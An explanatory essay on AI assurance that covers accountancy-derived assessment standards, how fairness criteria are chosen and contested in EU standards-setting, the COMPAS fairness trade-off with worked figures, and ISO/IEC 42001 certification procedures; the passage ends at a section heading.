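# AI assurance: what independent assessments of AI evaluate, and whether they meet business and public expectations

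## What AI assurance is and how an assessment is put together

AI assurance is the practice of checking an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion to people who have to decide whether to trust it. The system might be a chatbot, a medical device or a program that sorts loan applications. The people deciding might be a company's directors, a customer, a regulator, or someone whose loan application went through the program. Most of them lack the information or the expertise to examine the system themselves, so they rely on somebody else's examination. (Many of those who write about AI assurance also sell it, or represent professions that do, which is worth remembering when they describe its benefits.)

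### From accountancy to AI

The idea of assurance comes from accountancy. Lenders and shareholders rely on accounts drawn up by a company's managers but can't inspect the books, so an outside accountant checks the accounts and signs an opinion. Accountants also do this for other subjects, such as sustainability reports or a firm's internal controls. The general standard for that wider work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its rules are broad enough to fit almost any subject that somebody can measure or evaluate against a benchmark, and AI is an obvious candidate.

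Much of the British discussion goes back to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body. Its starting point was economic, in that companies were reluctant to invest in AI because they couldn't tell whether the systems would work as intended, and consumers were wary of the products. CDEI put this down to the difficulty of finding out reliably whether a system deserves trust, and then of explaining the evidence at a level that other people can use.

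In a longer version of the roadmap, CDEI distinguished trust, which is people's attitude towards a system, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. People can trust a bad system and run risks they don't know about, or distrust a good one and lose its benefits. CDEI aimed for "justified trust", where people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. On this view, an assessment that only makes people more confident has failed, because confidence should rise or fall with the evidence.

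CDEI hoped that Britain would have a thriving market in these services by December 2026. In 2021 it found the market fragmented, with little agreement about what to check AI systems for or which standards to use. Agreement was still lacking in mid-2025, when the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) held its first conference on the subject. According to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told the audience that AI assurance had no fixed definition. He offered a working definition in which an assessor uses evidence to judge whether an AI system meets the goals its makers or users have declared for it, as well as legal, engineering and ethical requirements. Mark Cankett, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, pointed out that finance has had more than 200 years to work out what the users of an assessment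 need from it.

### Audit, assurance, evaluation, certification

People use the terms of AI assurance inconsistently. *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper by the accounting firm EY, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), tries to clarify them. It reports that policy texts use "assurance", "audit", "certification", "verification" and several other words more or less interchangeably. Some people use "audit" for any evaluation by an outsider, including investigative journalism. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, requires a "bias audit", while the European Union's AI Act requires "conformity assessments". "Evaluation" can mean any assessment of AI or, as in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a way of measuring how well and how reliably a system performs.

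Even a single organisation can use the terms inconsistently. CDEI lists certification and conformity assessment as separate techniques, then describes conformity assessment as including certification. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which tests products and certifies companies, mostly avoids the word "assurance". Tim McGarr of BSI told the ICAEW conference that it prefers "conformity assessment", which it divides into testing for products and certification for organisations.

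"Certification" probably has the most settled meaning of these terms. It means that an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met a set standard. Certifiers can themselves be accredited. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service checks that certifiers such as BSI are competent to certify. Many assessments produce a report but no certificate.

EY avoids this problem by calling all of these "AI assessments", meaning "structured evaluations of a defined subject matter" that lead to an outcome, judgment or conclusion. The definition is loose, because an "outcome" could be nearly anything, so a two-week investigation and a short questionnaire both qualify. Even so, a broad term causes less confusion than a precise one that everybody uses differently.

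In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University distinguish assurance from audit by scope, timing and purpose. Audits look at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and are more punitive because they determine what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance also covers how people designed, built and deployed the system, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working constructively with the people responsible to reduce the risks. The researchers therefore treat an audit as one large component of assurance. They tried out their own assurance procedure on two real systems. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much the same thing, but chose "assurance" partly for its connotations, because they want evaluation to be a continuing, often voluntary effort at improvement.

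The distinction is useful for describing two styles of work, but it reflects accountants' usage less accurately. The full title of ISAE 3000 refers to "assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of historical financial information", so for accountants an audit is a kind of assurance, distinguished by its financial subject. The idea that assurance is constructive also fits their usage poorly, because IAASB excludes consulting and advisory work from its definition of assurance, although an accountant may do both within one larger job. Emre Kazim, who runs the AI governance company Holistic AI, likened assurance to a medical diagnostic at the ICAEW conference. The assessor finds risks, the company takes remedial action, and everyone can then be confident in the patient. Under the accountants' rules, finding and reporting the problem is assurance, but helping to fix it is advice. The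 difference matters because an assessor who helped to repair a system has an interest in saying that the repair worked.

### The parts of an engagement

Accountants call a single commissioned piece of work an engagement. CDEI adopted their list of the five elements of an engagement: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. For example, suppose a company receives thousands of job applications a year and buys software to rank the applicants. The software scores each application, and recruiters interview people from the top of the list. The company now wants an assessment.

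The three parties are the one responsible for the thing under assessment, the practitioner who assesses it, and the users who will rely on the result. In AI, the first two are often called the "auditee" and the "assessor". The hiring case doesn't fit this scheme neatly because responsibility is split. A vendor built the ranking model, but the employer decided which jobs to use it for and how far down the list recruiters would read. An assessor who works for the vendor may never see this employer's applicants, and one who works for the employer may never see inside the model. IAASB uses a separate term, the engaging party, for whoever hires the assessor. It defines the intended users as the people the assessor expects to use the report, so a rejected applicant might not be one, even though they could care about the result more than anyone.

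The labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" describe who does the assessing. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks its own work, as when the vendor tests its own ranking model. In a second-party assessment, the checker has an interest as a user or customer, as when the employer tries the software on last year's applications before buying it. A third party is independent of both. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anybody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, their definition would include the developer's own internal audit department, so readers of a "third-party assessment" have reason to ask which meaning applies.

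CDEI requires that the subject matter of an assessment be identifiable and that an assessor can measure or evaluate it consistently. "Our hiring AI" is too vague. The subject could be the model, the data that the vendor trained it on, the rankings it produced last year, or the company's procedures for using it, and an assessment of one of these may reveal very little about the others. IAASB also distinguishes the underlying subject matter from *information* about it. The rankings are subject matter, while a statement by the company that its software selects men and women at equal rates is information, produced by measuring the rankings against a benchmark. An assessor can check the company's statement, which accountants call an attestation engagement, or measure the rankings and report the result, which they call a direct engagement. In an attestation engagement, the company has chosen what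 to claim, and the assessor's conclusion covers only that claim.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the assessor measures the subject matter. They can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy, and they need to be definite enough for different assessors to apply them with reasonably consistent results. For example, a requirement that software be fair is too vague, but it could be replaced with a requirement that the software select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it selects men. Assessors could apply that criterion consistently even if they disagreed with it as a definition of fairness.

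Evidence has to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant to the question and the assessor can rely on it. Neither makes up for a lack of the other. Ten million rankings from the vendor's other customers could be poor evidence about a company that hires for different jobs from a different pool of people. A live demonstration on six of the company's own applicants is relevant, but six applicants are too few.

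The last element is the conclusion, which some AI assessments lack. EY notes that some assessments contain an explicit opinion while others only summarise the procedures the assessor performed. Accountants treat the second type as a different service ("agreed-upon procedures") and don't count it as assurance, because it leaves users to draw their own conclusion. When assessors can't get the evidence they need and a qualified conclusion isn't enough, the IAASB requires them to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

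### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two reports can reach a favourable conclusion about the same system after very different amounts of work. Accountants therefore define two levels of assurance by what IAASB calls engagement risk, the risk that the assessor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance involves less work and accepts a higher risk.

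The conclusion is worded positively for reasonable assurance and negatively for limited assurance, according to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note from the Institute of Certified Public Accountants of Kenya (ICPAK) on a newer standard for sustainability reports. For the employer's claim about equal selection rates, the positive form would be roughly, "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." The negative form would be closer to, "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is materially wrong."

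The first conclusion commits the assessor to a view of the statement. The second, which a quick reader could mistake for the same message, reports that a restricted search turned up no serious problem. Its value depends on how hard the assessor looked. IAASB requires the work to be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which can still be far below reasonable assurance.

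Limited and reasonable assurance describe how sure the assessor is that the information is right when judged against the criteria, not how good the system is. If the criteria require little, an assessor can be very sure that they are met and still have shown little about the system. EY found large differences between policy frameworks in the level of confidence an assessment is supposed to deliver, what it covers and who may carry it out.

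### Three kinds of assessment

EY, ACCA and IFAC sort AI assessments into three types, and the company with the ranking software could commission any of them.

In a governance assessment, the assessor checks whether the company has suitable policies, processes and people in place to manage the system. For the ranking software, this includes checking whether a specific person is responsible for it, whether the recruiters have learned when to overrule it, and whether somebody at the company will notice if the vendor changes the model.

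A conformity assessment checks whether the software, or the company's use of it, complies with a law, regulation, standard or other stated requirement. Employers in New York City, for example, are subject to Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to calculate how often the software selects people, or how it scores them, by categories such as sex, race and ethnicity.

A performance assessment measures, usually in numbers, how well the software does its job. It checks whether the applicants the software ranks highly turn out to be good at the work, whether the same application gets the same score twice, and whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than about others.

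A pass on one of these is weak evidence of a pass on the others. The company could have a named owner for the software, well-trained recruiters and thorough records, and still use a ranking unrelated to ability. A ten-person firm with no AI policy could have a model that ranks applicants very well. Software that shuffled applications at random would select people from every group at about the same rate if there were many applicants. It would therefore do very well on the calculations that Local Law 144 requires, but it would be useless for choosing whom to interview.

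EY acknowledges in a footnote that the categories overlap. Its example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An assessor who checks a company against it is examining both the company's governance and its conformity with a standard. The New York bias audit is both a conformity and a performance assessment, since the law requires it and the auditor measures what the software does. The overlap seems to arise because "governance" and "performance" describe what the assessor examines, while "conformity" describes where the criteria come from. Any governance or performance assessment is also a conformity assessment if its criteria come from a law or a published standard.

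The question of whether a company should use AI for a task at all does not fit easily into EY's scheme. Kazim told the ICAEW conference that Holistic AI works in three layers. The first is technical, the second covers controls, documentation and responsibilities, and in the third the company asks itself whether it really wants to go ahead. An employer could pass all three of EY's assessments without anybody having asked whether software should rank its applicants.

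### The expectation gap

People who rely on an assessment often believe that it establishes more than it does. Accountants have argued about this "expectation gap" for half a century. ACCA traces the phrase to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, who used it for the difference between the performance auditors expected of themselves and what users of accounts expected of them. *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1997) recounts Tweedie's 1987 complaint that the public wanted a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net for its money.

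Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, thought that the early definitions were too narrow because they ignored the possibility that auditors simply do their work badly. Porter (1990), in *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, a doctoral thesis, measured the gap from what society expects of auditors to how society thinks they perform, and divided it into parts. Porter drew on a postal survey in New Zealand that asked people with a connection to auditors which duties auditors should have. The published study followed in 1993, and Pierce and Kilcommins report its estimate for each part:

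- Unreasonable expectations made up 34% of the gap. These are duties that people expect of auditors but that auditors could not reasonably perform. Porter's test for "reasonable" was that a duty should fit the auditor's role in society and be worth its cost.
- Deficient standards made up 50%. Here the expectation is reasonable, but no law or professional standard obliges auditors to meet it.
- Deficient performance made up 16%. The duty exists, and auditors fail to carry it out, or people believe that they fail.

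All three can occur in the hiring case. An applicant who takes a favourable assessment as a guarantee that the software will never misjudge anyone expects something no assessor could deliver. If the rules require a comparison by sex and race only, but an applicant assumes that someone also checked for disability, the standard is deficient. If the rules do require the disability check and the assessor skips it, the assessor's performance is deficient.

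The percentages are rough, and Porter's 2004 restatement of the same survey gives different shares, for reasons that aren't clear. The figures also cover only one country in 1989. In *Audit expectation*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland, Porter and Catherine Gowthorpe later compared the gap in Britain in 1999 with the gap in New Zealand in 1989 and 1999.

Dividing the gap into parts is useful mainly because each part has its own remedy. Porter recommended education and better communication for unreasonable expectations, wider standards for duties that auditors ought to have, and stricter enforcement for bad work. Professions tend to prefer education and communication. There is some evidence that education works, within limits. Pierce and Kilcommins surveyed business and accounting students at the start and end of an academic year, and misunderstanding of the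 existing rules fell significantly only among those who had studied auditing. But they also record objections to relying on education. The Canadian accountants' institute concluded in 1988 that the public knew little about auditors' duties but mostly wanted reasonable things, which the profession should try to provide. Sikka and colleagues argued in 1992 that education was the profession's way of narrowing the gap on its own terms.

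The same disagreement is likely to come up over AI. EY advises policymakers to address expectation gaps by telling people what AI assessments involve and what their limits are. That is Porter's first remedy, and on the 1993 figures for New Zealand it would deal with about a third of the gap. EY separately recommends clearer standards and better-qualified assessors. Porter could identify which expectations went beyond financial auditors' existing duties because company law and auditing standards set those duties out. Many AI assessors have no comparable list of duties. When an assessment of ranking software disappoints an applicant, it can be hard to say whether the applicant expected too much or the assessor should have done more.

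## Where the criteria come from

The result of an assessment depends on what somebody decided to check for, often long before the assessor arrived. A company's board might ask whether its ranking software is fair, and the assessor might answer that it passes because it selected women at 83% of the rate at which it selected men. To make that answer possible, somebody started from a value, fairness, and chose a property of the software to stand for it, such as men and women having the same chance of selection. They then chose a measure of that property, the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, and set a threshold of four-fifths, below which the software fails.

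The later choices can reverse the result, even though they look technical. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software shortlists 300 men and 250 women. Recruiters then interview only the top 100, of whom 60 are men and 40 are women. The women's selection rate is 83% of the men's if "selected" means shortlisted, so the software passes, but 67% if it means interviewed, so the software fails. With a threshold of nine-tenths, it fails under both definitions. Someone who thinks fairness means equal chances for equally able applicants would want to test a different property, and would need to find out which applicants were able.

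EY warns that terms such as "fairness", "trustworthiness" and "transparency" are ambiguous until someone defines them. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, has identified six main types of explanation for a decision made with AI, so calling a system transparent could mean at least six things. Lawmakers who share a value can also disagree about how to measure it. New York City, Colorado and Illinois all have rules on assessing bias in hiring, but EY found that their requirements differ.

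### The accountants' tests

Before accepting work under ISAE 3000, an accountant has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, using five tests set by the IAASB. Applying these tests to "the software is fair" and to the four-fifths criterion for women shows how they work.

- Relevance means that the resulting information helps the intended users to make decisions. Directors want to know whether the software is fair, but a report that calls it "fair" is little help if they can't tell what the assessor found. The four-fifths criterion helps directors who worry about a sex discrimination claim. It doesn't help them decide whether the software picks good workers.
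- Completeness means that the information omits nothing likely to affect those decisions. "Fair" seems complete because it takes in everything, although nobody could check that an assessor had covered it all. The four-fifths criterion is clearly incomplete, since it leaves out race, age and disability, as well as whether the software makes more mistakes about women than about men.
- Reliability means that different assessors would get reasonably consistent results. "Fair" is too vague for that, while the four-fifths criterion passes once somebody has specified what counts as selection and over what period.
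- Neutrality means that the information is free from bias. "Fair" allows the company to use whichever meaning suits it. The four-fifths criterion looks neutral, but in this wording it protects only women, and software that selected men at half the women's rate would pass. The impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, avoids this problem.
- Understandability means that the intended users can understand the information. Everybody understands "fair", but they don't all understand the same thing by it. The four-fifths criterion is simple arithmetic, though some readers will take a pass to mean that the software doesn't discriminate.

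The measurable version is much more reliable but less complete. An assessor can restore some of the completeness by adding criteria for race, disability and error rates, but each addition makes the report harder to understand. The IAASB leaves the weight of each test to the accountant's professional judgment. It also accepts that criteria suitable for reporting to a regulator may not suit a wider readership, and requires that the intended users be able to see the criteria.

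An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable, and can't get them changed, must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. If the problem emerges after they have accepted, they must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim a conclusion. These strict rules don't bind the many AI assessors who are not accountants and don't claim to follow the standard.

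### Five sources

How closely an accountant has to examine criteria depends partly on where they come from. IAASB presumes that criteria in a law or regulation are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It presumes the same of criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a "transparent due process", if those criteria are relevant to what users need to know, but makes no such presumption about criteria from other sources.

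Legislators have the best claim to decide how much unfairness is too much, because voters can remove them. Companies and campaigners lobby them, and most of the people whom the software will judge at least have a vote. Technical knowledge is scarcer. Laws are also slow to change, so a measure in a statute can outlast the technology it was meant for. The temptation for legislators is to agree on a word and leave the number to somebody else. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable". As Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out, legislators left it to standards bodies to work out what such words mean in practice. (Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and its report is openly critical of the arrangement.)

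Standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write detailed technical documents that their members agree by consensus. Members usually bear their own costs, which favours large companies over small ones and over the people whom AI systems affect. Consensus takes time. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but the work was still unfinished in February 2026. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee responsible, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements, and that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. For example, a standard might list steps for finding and correcting bias in a dataset. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time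 participant in standard-setting, objected that a company could complete every step and still have a harmful system.

Industry consortia and other private schemes, such as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, can move faster because fewer people have to agree. Their members are mostly companies with a product to sell or a risk to insure, and the public is not represented. These companies are likely to favour their existing practices, and may set requirements that a new competitor would struggle to meet. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models combines this approach with a public one. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and a first draft appeared in November 2024, less than four months after the AI Act entered into force. But Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

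An auditee's own policies involve the fewest people, typically its managers, lawyers and engineers. The company can change them quickly, even after a bad result, and can limit them to what it already does. Still, an employer may know better than any committee what a particular job requires, and some companies hold themselves to more than the law demands. The IAASB treats criteria written for a single engagement as unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and it considers it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purpose. This acknowledgement is a weak safeguard when the engaging party is the company that wrote the criteria.

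Assessors who design their own criteria can tailor them to each client and revise them as the technology changes. The people who will read the report and the people the software is used to judge usually have no say in the criteria. Assessors are likely to favour qualities that their existing tools can measure, and those who sell a proprietary set of criteria have a reason to present it as sufficient.

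These sources also feed into each other. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. The closer the standard is to that policy, the less it costs the company to comply. One company's policy can therefore become a draft standard, and later a criterion that assessors apply with the force of law.

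### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The best evidence on who helps draft AI standards concerns Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which drafts them for two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission approves one of its standards, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public material for people described as taking part, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies (55% together). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society organisations.

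The drafts go to a vote among national delegations, so membership of the national committees matters too. Two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society, as did about 4% of the members of France's. EU law gives organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests a right to take part at the European level, but no vote.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. The Observatory sees no reason to think that self-reporting favours one group over another, but this seems optimistic, since consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

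In a reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission cited a different count. It came from a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by a task group within JTC 21, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the results cover only those who responded, and some independents may also work as consultants. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The Commission holds no official statistics. Companies and consultancies probably have around half the seats, and civil society organisations far fewer.

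The number of seats is a poor guide to influence anyway. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert said that people from seven countries who made very similar points turned out to have the same line manager. These are anonymous accounts that a campaign group collected, but the cost of taking part makes them plausible. The Commission, however, points out that the group representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and that the EU pays civil society to participate. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

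The Commission also defends industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is a good argument for much of the work, since somebody has to know how a model's error rate changes when its data changes, or whether two laboratories could repeat a test. But that knowledge helps mainly with choosing measures. It doesn't give anyone special authority to decide which property should stand for fairness, or how much risk job applicants should have to bear. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

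A dispute over the word "risk" shows how much a definition can matter. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, uses it to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to an expert who worked on both international and European standards, the ISO approach would have allowed companies to balance human rights against profit. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement. Outside review caught the problem, but the argument over the standard delayed the committee's work on quality management by more than a year.

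Such problems are harder for the public to catch because the committee's agendas, minutes and membership are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that standards get a meaningful review before the Commission approves them, but she wanted more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An accountant might reasonably doubt that JTC 21 follows the "transparent due process" that IAASB's presumption depends on. This may make little practical difference, since approved standards form part of EU law and the accountant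 could presume them suitable for that reason.

### When two fairness tests disagree

The choice of criteria matters most when reasonable tests give opposite answers about the same system. The best-known case is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analysed the same data and found that both claims held. She showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both must have different error rates for each group.

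The argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk.

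In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly labels *p*(1 − *FNR*)*N* of them high-risk. By the definition of *PPV*, there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* false alarms for every correct high-risk label. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

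If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different base rates *p*, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, *PPV* is 0.8 and *FNR* is 0.2 in both, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 60 |
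| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

A high-risk label is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the program passes the test that Northpointe used, which is called predictive parity. It fails error rate balance, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates, because non-reoffenders in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as those in group B. Adjusting the program only moves the problem. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would mean 140 false alarms instead of 60, and a high-risk label would then be right only 63% of the time in that group. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or if the program raises no false alarms at all. In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, the base rates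 were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (Whether recorded reoffending is a good measure of actual reoffending is a separate question, one of construct validity.)

The right test depends on what happens to people after they are labelled. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everybody else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. If a high-risk label adds 12 months in the example above, non-reoffenders in group A serve on average about 1.4 months more than those in group B. But some risk scores are meant to direct people towards help, and the same difference would then mean more help for group A. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, not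 a statistical one, and the formula doesn't determine which test to use.

The same arithmetic applies to the hiring software if "labelled high-risk" becomes "recommended" and "reoffends" becomes "would do the job well". With 1,000 applicants in each group, the software would recommend 500 from group A and 300 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.6, so the software fails the four-fifths threshold, even though its recommendations are equally accurate for both groups and it overlooks the same share of good applicants in each. A vendor who is free to choose between these tests can pick one that the software passes.

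### Who should choose, and when

The main argument for letting the assessor choose the criteria is that a company that knows its own figures can pick a test it will pass, while an independent assessor has less reason to. Assessors can also take account of how a particular client uses the system and respond to new technology without waiting for a committee. If the company doesn't know the criteria beforehand, it can't tune its software to meet them and neglect everything else.

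The main argument for fixing criteria in advance is that people can then compare results, which is why ACCA and EY want similar assessments to use consistent, clearly defined approaches. If one vendor's report gives an impact ratio and another's gives a positive predictive value, an employer choosing between the two products learns very little. Companies also need to know what they have to build. Fixed criteria constrain assessors as well, who could otherwise look at the data first and choose the test afterwards. (Large accounting firms gain commercially from standards that let them repeat the same work for many clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that EY and Deloitte each had several people on JTC 21. The argument from comparison is sound regardless.)

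Letting assessors choose the criteria also offers less protection if the company being assessed chooses the assessor. The company could look for an assessor whose preferred test it expects to pass, and would then in effect be choosing its own criteria, which independence was supposed to prevent. Fixed criteria have a different weakness, because every assessment that uses them misses whatever they leave out.

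A partial solution is to separate the criteria from the procedures used to check them. IAASB wants users to be able to see the criteria, but it also warns accountants that discussing detailed procedures with a client can make those procedures too predictable. A law could set the measure and the threshold in advance and let the assessor choose the test cases. The vendor of the ranking software would then know that the software's impact ratio had to reach 0.8, but not which applications the assessor would submit.

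That still leaves the choice between conflicting measures. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria. For hiring software, that would be a reason to consult employers and, if they count as users, applicants. A rule could also require assessors to publish the selection rate, positive predictive value and both error rates for every group, whichever measure determines whether the software passes, so that readers could at least see which tests it would have failed. For hiring, some of these figures would have to be estimates, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

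## Governance assessments: checking how an organisation manages its AI

In a governance assessment, the assessor doesn't have to choose between an impact ratio and a positive predictive value. The company makes that choice, and the assessor checks that it made one, wrote it down, put somebody in charge of it and acts on the results. The main international mechanism for this is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. (Accounting firms sell a related product, the SOC 2 report on a company's controls.)

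ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so companies can often extend a system they already have. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company with an in-house AI assistant, began by mapping the new requirements onto its existing security system.

### What the company decides

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The standard leaves most of the important decisions to the company.

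The company starts by setting the scope of the management system, which can cover just one part of a larger business. In that case, "organization" refers only to that part, and "top management" to the people who run it.

Next, the company assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the consequences and, where it can, the likelihood, and ranks the results. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. A vendor of ranking software, for example, has to consider what a wrong ranking does to an applicant, although its own managers decide how much of that risk to accept. The criticism that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation is therefore only partly fair.

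The company then selects controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it where it is. An annex to the standard lists 38, including recording where data came from, keeping logs while a system is in use, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The company doesn't have to use them all, and can add its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for every control it includes or excludes. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the company judged it unnecessary in its own risk assessment. A company that buys all its AI, for example, could reasonably leave out several of the controls on development.

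Finally, the company sets objectives, which should be measurable "if practicable". It monitors its progress, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have the intended effect. The company therefore has to check whether its controls work, but it decides how to check.

### What the certifier does

Two standards set the rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those certifying AI management systems. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has combined the two in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which describes the process in detail.

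The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of this stage is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors must also determine whether the company met its objectives and whether it identified the controls required by its risk assessment. A note in the standard adds that this is not an audit of legal compliance.

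Suppose the vendor requires a named engineer to sign off a fairness test before each release of the ranking software. The vendor made 40 releases last year and skipped the test for four of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random and asks for the signatures has a 57% chance of missing all four. Because a sample can miss such failures, auditors have to tell the client that they worked from one, and repeat it in their report. The client also knows the audit dates in advance, can object to particular auditors, and normally provides a guide to accompany each one. Certifiers can visit at short notice or unannounced, but mainly to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended client.

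If the auditor finds a missing signature, it is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor records the requirement and the evidence but must not suggest a cause or a solution, which the company has to work out itself. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants a certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify it within six months. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify the company.

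A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses these audits.

### Who checks the certifier

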